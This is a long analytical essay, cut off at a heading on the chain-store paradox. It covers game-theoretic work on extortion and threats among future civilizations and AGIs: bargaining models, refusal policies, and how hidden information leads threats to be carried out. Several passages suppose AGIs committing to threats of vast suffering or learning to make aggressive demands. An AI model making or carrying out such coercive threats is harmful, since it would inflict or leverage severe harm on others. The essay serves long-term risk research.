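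Views that limit how good a universe can be have the most to lose from threats. A small part of a vast universe is enough to satisfy them, but if they count goods and bads separately, a small part is also enough to reach their limit on how bad a universe can be.

Even without threats, two groups with linear views have little to trade when each wants every galaxy for a different purpose. Forethought compares them to two people who both care about worship but believe in different gods. Each would probably gain more by trading with an environmentalist than with the other believer. Groups with linear views could still gain a lot from extortion, because they value each extra galaxy as much as the last.

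Only one row of the table still has a good outcome if threats are carried out, but the rows aren't equally plausible, so we can't learn much by counting them. Forethought thinks we should be highly uncertain about which moral view is correct, and concludes that people should try hard to prevent such threats even if that requires some sacrifice. The middle column also depends on the share of resources being large enough to matter, and the essay doesn't estimate that share.

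### How much harm it would take

The following formula is our own illustration, not Forethought's. Suppose that groups spend a share *s* of all resources on carrying out threats, and that each unit spent in this way does *k* times as much harm as a unit spent elsewhere does good. If the future would be worth 1 without any carried-out threats, its net value is

(1 − *s*) − *ks*

This reaches zero when *s* = 1/(1 + *k*). If *k* is 1, carried-out threats have to take up half of all resources to cancel everything good. If *k* is 9, a tenth is enough, and if *k* is 99, a hundredth.

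Forethought makes a similar calculation in a footnote. If 1 percent of resources goes to worst-case threats and bads weigh the same as goods, the future loses 2 percentage points of its value, one because those resources no longer do any good and one because of the harm. If bads weigh 100 times as much, the same 1 percent makes the future's total value negative. The formula gives matching results of 0.98 and −0.01. The formula applies to linear views, where goods and bads simply add up, not to views with a ceiling or floor on value.

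If trade doubles the value each group gets, the future would be worth 1/2 without trade. Threats would then cancel just the gains from trade at half the shares given above, which is 25 percent for *k* = 1, 5 percent for *k* = 9 and 0.5 percent for *k* = 99. This assumes that groups unable to trade would also be unable to threaten each other.

Since nobody knows how much harm groups will carry out, *s* has to be an average over the possibilities. A 1 in 100 chance that threats take up a tenth of all resources gives an expected share of 0.1 percent. This lowers the future's expected value by 0.2 percent if *k* is 1, but by 10 percent if *k* is 99.

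However, *s* and *k* should not be chosen separately, because a threatener uses its own resources to produce harm and has no reason to threaten more than it needs to. If a target would give in to avoid a certain amount of harm, a threatener that can produce harm twice as efficiently needs only half the resources, and the total harm stays the same. A high *k* makes things worse mainly if threateners use it to demand more, or if threats require so few resources that more groups make them.

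### Whether harm is cheaper to produce than good

The value of *k* is partly a moral judgement. Some people think preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness, and would choose a high *k* even if the two took the same resources.

The rest of the case concerns what is physically possible. In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Shulman (2012) asks how much pleasure and how much pain an advanced civilization could produce with the same energy. Shulman expects the amounts to be equal by default, because pain and pleasure seem to make similar demands on memory, reflection and decision-making. The worst human pains seem stronger than the best pleasures, which may suggest otherwise, but Shulman attributes this difference to evolution. A deadly injury reduces an animal's reproductive success far more than a single act of sex can increase it, but the designers of an artificial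 mind wouldn't have to copy that pattern.

The commenter Gwern objected that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so pleasure might be intrinsically harder to create and maintain. Shulman replied that evolution had tied pain to damage in animals, but that artificial minds need not keep that link.

Knutsson (2017), in a reply to Shulman, doubts that the question is clear enough to answer. Nobody could tell whether a given amount of energy produces more fear or more pride without first defining a unit of each. Knutsson thinks nobody has yet defined units of pleasure and pain that let us subtract one from the other. Even if producing each took the same amount of energy, the equipment for one might take fewer resources or be easier to create. If there is no natural unit, no experiment can settle what *k* is, and people who disagree about it may be disagreeing about morality.

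Even if Shulman is right, *k* could be well above 1 in practice. It compares the harm from a threat with the good that resources do elsewhere, and people may use most resources for purposes that do little good. A threatener picks a harm that its target especially wants to avoid. Suppose that resources elsewhere achieve only 5 to 10 percent of the good they could, in line with MacAskill's estimate, and that threateners produce harm as efficiently as anyone could produce good. Then *k* is between 10 and 20, and carried-out threats cancel all the good done elsewhere if they take up between about 5 and 9 percent of resources. These figures are rough, because the estimate is an average over futures that may differ greatly.

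But *k* could also be close to zero. A carried-out threat is bad by the values of its target, who may be wrong about what matters. If monuments have no value, knocking down the builders' monuments would waste some effort but cause no other loss. Severe suffering is an exception because it is bad according to most moral views.

### What threats cost when targets give in

Threats could spoil a good future even if nobody carried one out. Forethought suggests that people with the right values may be less likely than others to make threats, and so could lose most of their resources through extortion. A group that gave each threatener a tenth of its remaining resources would have less than half of its original resources after seven threateners.

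These resources go to the threateners, so the loss depends on how much better the original owners would have used them. If the builders' neighbours hand over a tenth of their stars, *s* is zero and the formula gives a loss of zero. But on the view that monuments are worthless, the handover loses a tenth of what the neighbours could have achieved.

Forethought notes that the result of any bargaining depends on what would happen if the parties failed to agree. A group can therefore get better terms by making disagreement worse for the others, perhaps without stating a threat.

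Losses of this kind add to suffering only indirectly, by leaving the target with less to spend on preventing it. Forethought's claim that threats could take away most of the value of a future built on trade therefore holds whether targets give in or refuse. Its stronger claim, that threats could make such a future "worse than extinction", depends on groups carrying them out.

### The discussion so far

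Moorhouse and MacAskill warn about threats in Forethought's essay, but write that they "have not particularly dug into this issue", despite its importance. The only earlier discussions of threats they cite are one by Clifton and one by Baumann, so their concern isn't independent evidence that groups will carry out threats. They mention that some theories of rational choice may leave an agent more vulnerable to threats, but don't pursue the point. They also doubt that a legal system that could reliably prevent threats would be stable and acceptable to everyone.

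Blackmail could still be bad in expectation even if *moral realism* is true, meaning that there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks. A reader of Forethought's summary questioned this, suspecting that the worry assumes people are too confident in their moral views, which greater intelligence ought to correct. But a threatener can know what is right and not care. Forethought's essay argues that people might learn the correct moral view and still have little motivation to act on it. Moral knowledge could even make threats more harmful, because threateners would then know which outcomes are truly the worst.

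In 2012, a commenter on Shulman's post called Hedonic Treader anticipated much of the argument. The commenter suggested that a future with a lot of deliberately created pleasure is also more likely to contain a lot of deliberately created pain, since rivals would have reason to threaten powerful groups that care about pleasure and pain. Someone asked in reply whether threats of extreme pain would be more common than promises of extreme pleasure. They might be, since a threat that works, unlike a promise, doesn't have to be carried out. But people who receive what they were promised have a reason to deal with the same party again, while victims of extortion have a reason to resist.

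Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) argues that some kinds of trade could bring much larger gains than others. When two groups with linear views each own a galaxy, trade can at most double what each gets, because even a perfect compromise only makes the other group's galaxy as valuable to it as its own. Larger numbers of people can gain more by all contributing to something they each value a little. Suppose a million people own a galaxy each, and each would value filling it with copies of themselves 1,000 times as much as filling it with happy civilizations. If they all choose the civilizations, each person gets a million galaxies of them, which they value 1,000 times as much as one galaxy of copies. Each person would still prefer to leave the contributing to others, so the paper recommends spreading power widely while keeping some way to make people contribute, such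 as taxes.

Larger gains from trade would protect against threats less than one might expect. Threats cancel the gain if they take up half of 1/(1 + *k*) of resources when trade doubles value, or almost the full 1/(1 + *k*) when trade multiplies value by 1,000. With *k* = 99, even the larger share is only about 1 percent of resources. Spreading power widely could also increase the number of possible threateners.

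*Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, an online post about agreements for a world with human-level AI, suggests that even two separate systems might allow healthy competition and moral trade. In a March 2026 comment, the reader OscarD replied that war, threats and unhealthy competition also seem like important possibilities. OscarD would rather see the United States and China jointly produce a single superintelligent AI that aims at a shared idea of the good. This might leave no rival to make threats, but it would also leave nobody to trade with if the shared idea turned out to be wrong. Forethought similarly counts concentrated power as an obstacle to a good future because a small group is less likely to include anyone with the right values.

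## The case that capable agents would settle or refuse instead

A threat causes the threatened suffering only if it fails, and capable agents have good reason to prevent that. Carrying out a threat wastes resources, so both parties would do better to agree on something else. And threatening a target that is certain to refuse gains nothing. Someone who accepts both arguments will expect advanced agents to make few threats and carry out almost none.

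### Why there is always a better deal

The argument about waste comes from the study of war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why wars recur even though they are costly. He thinks an adequate answer must explain why the two sides failed to find a bargain that both preferred to fighting. A common answer, that each side expected to gain more than it would lose, doesn't explain this.

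In his example, two states are dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each on average, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. More generally, if the first state would win with probability *p*, and war would cost the first state *a* and the second *b*, measured as shares of the prize, both prefer any deal that gives the first state a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. The width of this range is the combined cost of war, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

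The range can disappear if the two sides disagree about who would win. If each is certain it will win, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 will satisfy both. Fearon also assumes that leaders don't enjoy gambling and that they can divide the prize.

The same holds in Clifton's threat game, where any payment below 10, including zero, would leave both sides better off than if the threat were carried out. A carried-out threat is in one respect more puzzling than a war, because the winner of a war at least gets the territory, while the monument builders would get no stars by creating suffering minds.

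### Replacing a fight with a lottery

Some prizes, such as a throne or a holy site, can't be divided. Clifton adapts an argument from the political scientist Robert Powell to show that the parties can still avoid a fight. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100 to each of them. The first has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and each would lose 20 by fighting, whoever won. On average, war is worth 40 to the first country and 20 to the second. If they instead run a war simulation that both trust and give the territory to the simulated winner, those averages rise to 60 and 40. Whatever the numbers, each country keeps the same chance of getting the territory and avoids the losses from fighting.

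Fearon mentions that Mafia dons have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families and so avoided wars. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, adds that even leaders who like to gamble would prefer a peaceful lottery to a destructive war with the same odds.

But a country that loses the lottery still has its army and may prefer to fight rather than accept the result. Powell compares the lottery to binding arbitration, which saves two companies the cost of a trial only if the loser can't go to court anyway.

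Advanced AI systems might be able to overcome the obstacles to a settlement. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (2022) discusses how artificial general intelligences (AGIs), AI systems whose broad abilities at least match those of people, could do so. Two AGIs could let each other inspect copies of themselves, or jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. Clifton also cites a theorem about agents that know each other's payoffs, can make commitments that depend on each other's commitments, and can draw lots together. For any efficient outcome that gives each agent more than it could guarantee itself alone, there is an equilibrium that achieves it.

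A lottery is harder to design for a threat than for a war, because carrying out a threat produces no winner, so there are no odds of winning for the lottery to match. The parties could toss a coin to decide whether the target pays 5 or nothing. Both would prefer this to the harm, but even odds are not an obvious choice, and a target that refuses to reward threats will not agree to pay half the time.

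### Nash's model of threats

John Nash had a theory of how such a payment would be set. His *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended his earlier work on bargaining to situations in which threats can play a role. *Commitments to Threat Strategies in Nash Bargaining* (Mao, 1993) explains that in Nash's model, each side first chooses a threat and then states what it wants. If the two sides fail to agree, they must carry out the threats they chose.

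Threats affect the deal by changing what each side would get if they failed to agree. Nash's solution is the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains compared with disagreement. In Clifton's game, disagreement gives the target −10 and the threatener −2. If the target pays *x*, it gains 10 − *x* and the threatener gains *x* + 2. The product is largest when each side gains 6, so the target pays 4 and the threatener doesn't carry out the threat.

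More generally, if payments are worth the same to both sides, the target pays half the difference between its loss from the threat and the threatener's. A threatener therefore wants a threat that hurts the target a lot and itself little. If the target's loss rose from 10 to 1,000, the payment would rise from 4 to 499, assuming the target had that much to give. Counterthreats reduce the payment. If the target could also threaten to impose a loss of 10 while losing 2 itself, the payment would fall from 4 to zero. In later work on the same kind of theory, Kohlberg and Neyman (2021) similarly expect players to maximize their total payoff and divide it according to their power to threaten.

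This result is reassuring about suffering, but not about justice. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) points out that Nash's solution with threats can leave a player worse off than a Nash equilibrium would. The target here loses 4, but would lose nothing if neither side could bind itself.

The model is reassuring only to the extent that we can rely on its second stage, where the two sides avoid harm because their demands are compatible. Their demands would also be compatible if both expected a payment of 1, or of 9. If the threatener asks for 5 and the target offers nothing, both carry out their threats in the model. Nash needed a further argument to single out one pair of demands, and economists have kept working on it. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, developed a suggestion that Nash had not pursued.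 They also extended the reasoning to parties who meet repeatedly and can sign contracts, a setting where enforcing threats is much less of a problem. But even a convincing argument for a payment of 4 prevents harm only if both parties accept it.

### Why capable agents might fail to settle

Clifton calls the claim that AGIs able to wage a costly conflict may not be able to avoid it "Capabilities aren't Sufficient". An early AGI might be able to start a destructive conflict before it can design a trustworthy successor or examine an opponent's inner workings, so it may be no better than people at making peace. An AGI that does know how to make itself more transparent might not risk taking the time to do so if its rivals would use that time to get ahead.

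These two problems belong to a period of transition, so an optimist can reply that the groups in the monument example will have had centuries to solve them. Clifton's third problem could last, because how willing a vast civilization is to fight may depend on so many details that others can find out only by running simulations that take a lot of computing power. It may also be hard to verify that the civilization has disclosed everything relevant. Even very capable agents could therefore keep making threats that fail because of hidden information.

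A greater ability to make commitments could also increase conflict at first, even though perfect commitment might make peace easy. Clifton notes that actors whose threats are more believable may commit to carrying them out more often, which could increase the total harm.

Powell shows that even parties who know everything about each other can fight when power is shifting. A declining state might accept peace if the rising state could promise not to exploit its future strength, but the rising state can't make such a promise binding. Suppose war destroys a fifth of what the two states are fighting over, and both care almost as much about the future as the present. By Powell's formula, the declining state attacks if it expects its chance of winning to drop by more than 25 percentage points. Concessions can themselves cause such a shift. If the neighbours gave up a tenth of their stars, the builders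 would be stronger when they next made a demand, so the neighbours might refuse even if they could easily do without those stars.

DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), objects that a strategy that risks conflict can still be the best one available to an agent that doesn't know what the other side will do, even though conflict is always wasteful in hindsight. A threatener that expects most targets to give in may accept that a few won't.

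DiGiovanni also separates two kinds of problem that people tend to group together as "cooperation". In the first, the parties agree on which outcome they want and only need a way to reach it, which smarter agents should be better at finding. In the second, a bargaining problem, the parties want different outcomes, and each may use its abilities to get its own way. Clifton's game is a bargaining problem because both sides prefer either payment, 0 or 5, to the harm, but disagree about which it should be. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* adds that skill at bargaining doesn't necessarily come with the other abilities that make an AI powerful.

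A reader of DiGiovanni's post asked why people shouldn't leave all this to future AIs, which ought to be better at decision theory than we are. DiGiovanni agrees that they can leave some of it, but worries that people may make bad decisions about commitments and build them into the first AGIs. This worry is plausible for systems that people design or train soon, but it applies less to groups far in the future, unless the early decisions are irreversible.

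### Why a target might refuse whatever the cost

If agents can't be sure of settling, a target can try to prevent threats by adopting a policy of refusing them. This can seem irrational because once the threatener in Clifton's game has bound itself, the target loses 5 by giving in and 10 by refusing. Under *causal decision theory*, an agent should choose the act with the best effects, so the target should give in. But a threatener that can predict that the target will give in will make the threat.

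Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, helped develop decision theories with different recommendations. According to *functional decision theory*, an agent should choose as though it were deciding what its decision procedure outputs everywhere, including in other agents' predictions of it. If the threatener predicted the target's choice by working through the same procedure, the target's choice to refuse also determines what the threatener predicted. Under *updateless decision theory*, an agent should follow the policy that looked best before it learned which situation it was in. Before any threat, the best policy against a good predictor is to refuse, so an updateless target refuses even after it is threatened.

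In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) applies similar reasoning to bargains. Two agents who can read each other's source code play four rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. They get 12 points each if both cooperate throughout and 8 each if neither ever does. One proposes to betray the other in a single round, which would give the betrayer 14 points and the victim 9. The victim would still get more than the 8 points from never cooperating, but Yudkowsky considers it obvious that a rational agent should refuse, because otherwise anyone who read its code would offer it only that deal. He proposes that an agent should accept less than the fair outcome only if its opponent also gets less than the fair outcome, and notes that this rule "precludes giving in to a threat of blackmail".

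The effect of a refusal policy in Clifton's game depends on the threatener. The table gives the target's payoff.

| Target's policy | Threatener that predicts the policy and responds to it | Threatener that commits regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Give in | −5 | −5 |
| Refuse | 0 | −10 |

A policy of refusing works against a threatener that responds to it, because the threatener makes no threat and the target suffers no harm for refusing. If all threateners responded this way and all targets refused, nobody would make or carry out a threat.

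A target that follows causal decision theory can also get this benefit. As DiGiovanni points out, it can bind itself to refuse, as long as it does so early enough for the threatener to see. Functional and updateless decision theory matter mainly for a target that never had the chance to bind itself.

### Threateners that ignore the policy

The second column of the table shows the main weakness of refusal. A policy of refusal can deter a threatener only if the threatener chooses its own policy in response, and DiGiovanni asks why we should be confident that it will. The target doesn't adjust its policy to the threatener's commitments, because doing so would let others exploit it. A threatener can reason the same way. If it responds to promises to refuse, everyone will make them, so it may decide to ignore them and threaten everyone.

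Suppose a share *f* of threateners ignore the target's policy, and the rest make a threat only if they expect to profit. A target that always gives in loses 5 each time, while one that always refuses loses 10*f* on average. Refusing is therefore better for the target if *f* is below one half, which is Ellsberg's critical risk again. If one threatener in 20 ignores the policy, a target that refuses loses only 0.5 on average, a tenth of what it would lose by giving in. But refusing also means that 5 percent of encounters end with the threat carried out, whereas none would if the target gave in.

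The threshold for *f* and the critical risk both fall as the harm grows, so refusing the worst threats is worthwhile only if *f* is tiny. If the target made an exception for the worst threats, threateners who learned of it would make those threats.

The case for refusal is strongest if *f* is close to zero. One might hope it is, because a threatener that ignores a determined refuser's policy loses 2. But a threatener that can't tell targets apart still gains on average in Clifton's game if more than two in seven give in, so a target may need other targets to refuse too in order to deter threats.

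DiGiovanni doubts the view, held by some, that advanced agents will converge on the same way of reasoning, so that one agent's decision to be fair would imply that the others were being fair too. Two agents may accept the same decision theory and still model a situation differently, notice different evidence, or use different shortcuts. There is also probably no single best bargaining method for them to converge on, because how well a method works depends on whom an agent meets. For example, an AI may learn to make aggressive demands if the agents it develops among usually give in, and to avoid such demands if they usually refuse.

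DiGiovanni thinks updateless reasoning doesn't help here and may be part of the problem. When both agents refuse to take account of each other's demands, they are back in a game of Chicken, where each can bet that the other will swerve. Even if both reason flawlessly, they can crash because they started with different expectations.

Competition also may not favour agents with these theories. Defenders of the theories often argue that such agents do better than causal ones, but DiGiovanni replies that causal agents can get the same advantages by making commitments. DiGiovanni also cites research in which some reinforcement learning methods, which train an AI by rewarding it, produced behaviour closer to causal decision theory.

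DiGiovanni disputes an argument that smart agents would avoid catastrophic conflict, but still expects them to avoid it for the most part. Aggressive demands are riskier than fair ones because fewer agents will accept them. This is a reason to expect *f* to be small, but it doesn't show that *f* is small enough when the stakes are astronomical.

### Fair demands that look like threats

A refuser also has to recognize threats. Yudkowsky's rule assumes a definition of the fair outcome, and he calls that definition "magical". Fairness is hard to define partly because there is no standard scale for comparing what two agents want, so there is no obvious way to split things evenly between them.

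With blackmail, the fair outcome is the baseline, but groups can disagree about what the baseline is. Suppose that the builders use some process that makes minds suffer, and offer to stop if their neighbours pay for a replacement. The neighbours can't observe whether the builders would have used the process if they had no neighbours, so a strict policy of refusal might lead them to turn down an honest offer that was the cheapest way to prevent a lot of suffering.

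Suppose the neighbours announce a blockade until the builders stop. They see this as enforcing a basic moral rule. The builders see a demand backed by a harm that the neighbours wouldn't otherwise want to inflict, which is a threat by the definition used here. If the builders never give in to threats and the neighbours never abandon a just demand, the blockade goes ahead and the suffering continues, with each group believing it is resisting exploitation.

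Yudkowsky's proposal leaves some room for honest disagreement of this kind. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose one agent thinks the fair result is 12 points each, while the other thinks it is 11 for the first agent and 13 for itself. The first agent can accept a deal that gives it 10 points and the second agent 11. Both do better than the 8 each would get by fighting, but the second agent gains nothing by insisting on its own idea of fairness, because it would have got 12 by accepting the first agent's.

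Stuart Armstrong, a commenter on the post, suggested a less wasteful rule that gives each agent what the other considers its fair share, which here gives them 11 and 12. Under this rule, each agent's stated idea of fairness affects only the other's payoff. Another commenter noticed that an agent could therefore threaten to state a less generous idea of fairness without lowering its own payoff, which would create a new opportunity for blackmail.

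These procedures also require both sides to take part. DiGiovanni imagines an AI called Friendly, which shares human values, and another called Clippy, which doesn't. Clippy expects Friendly to back down in an ordinary confrontation. If Clippy agrees to a procedure that makes disagreement less harmful, Friendly will have less to fear and may demand more, so Clippy stays out. Friendly could promise not to demand more, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded if Clippy had stayed out. The builders' painful process faces the same obstacle, because the facts in dispute there are also about something that never happened.

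Even parties that agree on what is fair may misread each other's demands. In *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining*, Wolitzky (2022) studies a model in which one player claims resources and another, who sees the claim only imperfectly, accepts or contests it. Conflict sometimes occurs even though both players know each other's preferences perfectly, and it becomes more likely as the observations get noisier. A group that refuses a demand it wrongly thinks is excessive suffers the full consequences of refusing and deters nobody, because the other side wasn't trying to exploit it.

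### Refusing only some of the time

A target can refuse at random instead of every time, just often enough to make the threat unprofitable. Yudkowsky and others have defended a popular version of this idea, which DiGiovanni describes as rejecting unfair demands in proportion to how unfair they are.

For example, suppose two people are dividing $10. One proposes a split, and if the other rejects it, neither gets anything. The responder considers $5 each fair, but the proposer demands $6. If the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, the proposer gets slightly less than $5 on average and would have done better to ask for $5. The responder still gets about $3.33 on average, whereas always rejecting the demand would leave them with nothing. If the proposer demanded $9, the responder would accept with a probability slightly below 5/9. Small disagreements about fairness therefore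 lead to only a small chance of conflict.

The method requires more frequent refusal against pure threats, because the threatener's fair gain is zero. If a threatener demands *D* and would lose *k* by carrying out the threat, the target has to refuse with a probability of at least *D*/(*D* + *k*) to keep the threatener from profiting on average. In Clifton's game, this is 5/7, so a target facing a threatener that can't be deterred would lose about 8.6 on average, instead of the 10 it would lose by always refusing. If the demand were only 1, the target could refuse a third of the time. But if the demand were 5 and the threatener would lose only 0.1 by carrying out the threat, the target would have to refuse about 98 percent of the time.

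So random refusal helps most when the demand is modest and the threat would take a lot of resources to carry out. When a threat would take very few, the target's policy is almost the same as always refusing. The method always requires threateners that respond to incentives and a target that follows through on the refusals it draws. If a target secretly gave in whenever the harm looked too frightening, and others could tell, it would soon lose the benefit.

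### Evidence that would help to settle the dispute

DiGiovanni and the defenders of refusal all expect capable agents to avoid most conflicts. They disagree about the exceptions, and *f* is a useful summary of that disagreement. Researchers could try to estimate *f* in AI systems by giving them games like Clifton's and letting each system read the other's policy. If the systems stopped making threats when they saw that the target would refuse, even when they could bind themselves before looking, this would support the case for refusal. If many of them preferred to bind themselves without looking, it would support DiGiovanni. The results might not apply to independent civilizations, because AI systems trained on much of the same text may share ideas about fairness that those civilizations would not.

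Theoretical work could also help by defining the fair outcome in a way that agents with very different values would have reason to adopt independently. This would fill the largest gap in Yudkowsky's proposal. The definition would have to cover disputes over the baseline, where agents can't agree on who is threatening whom.

The settlement argument depends heavily on which abilities AI systems acquire first. If they can inspect one another and sign binding treaties before they can do enormous damage, most of the early dangers Clifton describes disappear. If they can do such damage first, the agents that survive to sign treaties may already have made commitments that no treaty can undo.

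## Threats carried out because of hidden information or reputation

When both sides know each other's payoffs, a threatener that can commit to carrying out its threats threatens only targets that will give in, so it never has to harm anyone. If it can't tell which targets will give in, it may do best to threaten all of them and accept that some threats will fail. If it expects to make many threats in the future, it may carry out a failed one so that later targets believe it. In both cases, harm can occur even though each side acts sensibly on what it knows.

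### Targets that never give in

Suppose that a share *r* of targets never give in, either because they have a policy of refusing all threats or because they consider giving in worse than the harm. The other targets give in to any threat they believe. The threatener must commit to carrying out its threat before it can find out which kind of target it faces. With the payoffs from Clifton's threat game, it gains 5(1 − *r*) − 2*r* on average from a threat, so making threats is still worthwhile as long as *r* is below 5/7.

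If one target in five is resolute, the threatener expects to carry out one threat in five. It makes the threats anyway because it still expects to gain an average of 3.6 per threat.

A smaller demand could avoid the harm. Suppose the resolute targets would pay 1 but not 5. The threatener could then ask everyone for 1 and never have to carry out a threat. But asking for 5 gains it 3.6 on average, so it makes the larger demand. It would prefer to ask for 1 only if more than four in seven targets were resolute. Scholars of war call this a risk-reward trade-off, since a side that asks for more gets more when it succeeds but fails more often.

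### From modest stakes to vast harm

Now suppose a target that refuses loses 1,000 instead of 10, while the threatener still loses 2 by carrying out the threat. The target's loss doesn't appear in the formula, so the threatener still expects to gain 3.6 and makes the same choice. It still carries out one threat in five, but the average harm per threat made rises from 2 to 200. A threatener could therefore cause suffering far out of proportion to the few stars it might gain or the little material it might lose.

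The example assumes that a larger harm takes no more effort to inflict and provokes no more retaliation. This assumption need not hold exactly. If one target in five is resolute, threats remain worthwhile until carrying one out reduces the threatener's payoff by 20, ten times the reduction in Clifton's game. But other groups that object to suffering might well impose a larger loss than that, and they would have more reason to do so as the harm grew.

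Targets also have to keep refusing as the threatened harm grows. A target that refuses because it would lose 50 by giving in will refuse when the harm is 10 and give in when it is 1,000. If the larger harm reduced the share of resolute targets from 0.2 to 0.002, the average harm would be back at 2. A target that weighs its options won't accept an expected loss greater than its loss from giving in. Average harm of 200 in a dispute over 5 therefore has to come from targets that refuse on principle, misjudge the threatener, or would find giving in disastrous.

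However, the threatener has a reason to choose the larger harm only if the larger threat persuades some of the refusers. Suppose it persuades half of them, so that the resolute share *r* falls from 0.2 to 0.1. The threatener's average gain rises from 3.6 to 4.3, and the average harm rises from 2 to 100. The danger is therefore greatest when many targets give in to bigger threats but a stubborn minority still refuses.

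### When a peaceful settlement exists

States that might go to war have a similar problem, because neither knows exactly what the other would accept. In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, Fey and Ramsay ask whether any procedure, such as direct talks, mediation or arbitration, could guarantee peace between them. They assume only that either state can reject a settlement and fight. They use the *revelation principle*, which holds that if the states can reach an outcome through some procedure, they can also reach it through a simple one in which each reports its private information and has no reason to lie. So if no simple procedure of this kind guarantees peace, no procedure does.

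Whether a procedure can guarantee peace between two states depends on what they are hiding. Suppose both know the odds of victory, but neither knows how willing the other is to bear the losses of a war. An arbitrator can divide the prize according to the odds, and both states will accept, because fighting would bring them the same share on average, minus those losses. But any procedure that guarantees peace must give a state the same share on average however resolute it is. If resolute states got more, less resolute ones would pretend to be resolute, and without a risk of war nothing would deter them. So a state can get a larger share for its resolve only if there is some chance of war.

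Peace is harder to guarantee when the states hide their strength. A strong state expects to do well in a war, so it will accept only a generous settlement. A peaceful procedure must offer weak states the same settlement, since they can pretend to be strong. Fey and Ramsay show that such a procedure exists only if war is costly enough. The threshold for the two states' combined cost, as a share of the prize, is the sum of the chances of winning that each would expect if it were as strong as possible, minus 1. For example, if each state is equally likely to be strong or weak, a strong state beats a weak one 80 percent of the time, and equals have even odds, then a strong state expects to win 65 percent of the time. Twice 0.65 is 1.3, so war must cost the two states at least 0.3 of the prize between them. If it would cost only 0.2, an outside power could still secure peace by contributing the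 missing 0.1.

In Fey and Ramsay's model, a peaceful procedure always exists when a conflict would cost the two sides more in total than the prize is worth. They note that real wars rarely cost that much, but carrying out a threat of astronomical harm easily would. If the target would lose 1,000 and the threatener 2 in a dispute over 5, their combined loss would be about 200 times the amount in dispute.

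The parties may not use that procedure, though. The threatener in the earlier example could keep the peace by asking every target for 1, but it does better by asking for 5. Fey and Ramsay discuss a model in which one state makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer to another whose strength it doesn't know. A threatener that has bound itself to a demand has made this kind of offer. In the model, if every level of strength within some range is equally likely, peace requires war to be twice as damaging as it would have to be under the best procedure.

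The result also assumes the two sides agree on how likely each level of strength is and how strength affects the odds of victory. Clifton suggests they could leave these estimates to a third party, but it isn't clear what would make both sides trust it.

### Why parties misstate their resolve

The threatener learns nothing when a target says it will never give in, because both resolute and ordinary targets would say so. An ordinary target has a reason to bluff because it loses 5 if the threatener sees through it and nothing if the threatener believes it. Threateners similarly have a reason to exaggerate their readiness to act.

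Revealing the truth about itself can also leave a party worse off. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) examines dealings in which one side sets the terms and, if it knew everything about the other side, would give that side only the least it would accept. In some equilibria, a party that can prove facts about itself ends up worse off than if it could not. Similarly, a target that would pay up to 9 to avoid a harm of 10 should hide this from a threatener that is asking for 5.

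Trager (2013), in *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve*, finds that a state that makes a larger demand can look more willing to fight, even if it gives up nothing by making the demand. This happens when both sides share the benefits of avoiding conflict, and when a state that makes a believable high demand still can't be sure of getting its way. Trager contrasts this with the ultimatum game, in which one side makes a final offer. Extortion backed by a binding threat is closer to the ultimatum game, so Trager's result is of little use there.

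### Proving one's resolve

Suppose instead that resolute targets can prove they are resolute. They do so, and the threatener leaves them alone and infers that any target without a proof will give in. Economists call this process *unraveling*. The resolute targets now lose nothing instead of 10, and the ordinary ones still give up 5. The threatener's average gain per target rises from 3.6 to 4 because it no longer makes threats that fail.

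Unraveling can fail if proving one fact would also reveal another. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, adapt an example in which a country doesn't know whether its neighbour's army is strong. A strong neighbour could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover which of two places is its weak point. The first country would launch a surprise attack if it knew the weak point, but it wouldn't guess, because it would lose more by attacking the wrong place than it would gain by attacking the right one. A strong neighbour therefore keeps the inspectors out, and if the first country thinks that a strong army is unlikely enough, they end up in a war that both would have preferred to avoid. Inspectors who could assess the army without finding the weak point would solve the problem, but Clifton warns that it may be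 difficult to limit what they learn.

In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, *conditional disclosure*, each party commits to following an agreed plan and to revealing its private information only to parties that have made a matching commitment. The others reveal nothing to a party that hasn't made this commitment, and they punish it. If parties can do this, they always have an efficient equilibrium available, meaning that no alternative would be better for everybody. Carrying out a threat is inefficient, so no efficient equilibrium includes a carried-out threat.

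Two computer programs whose commitments depend on each other could get stuck, each waiting for the other to decide. DiGiovanni and Clifton's programs simulate each other but have a small probability of cooperating without checking, which eventually ends the loop but also lets others exploit them slightly. AI systems could protect their secrets by putting copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies would read each other's code. The copies would report back only what both sides had agreed to reveal, and the box would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out more.

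DiGiovanni and Clifton describe their framework as an idealized standard that neither AI systems nor human institutions could meet when they wrote. A party would have to show that the code it shares controls its behaviour. AI systems from different developers might also be unable to understand each other's commitments unless the developers had planned for this. And the parties might not choose the equilibrium that is best for the target, since an outcome in which the target pays 5 is also efficient. Conditional disclosure can therefore prevent the harm from hidden information, but not extortion.

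A party may also find it hard to prove that it has held nothing back. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender that publicly commits to one test, can then run more in private, and chooses which of the extra results to show. If the audience is uncertain enough about how many extra tests the sender could run, and the sender could gain by being selective, the sender does worse than if it could commit to running only the first test. A group might try to prove its resolve by showing others how simulated copies of it respond to threats, but the audience would have to wonder whether it had left out copies that gave in.

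### The chain-store paradox

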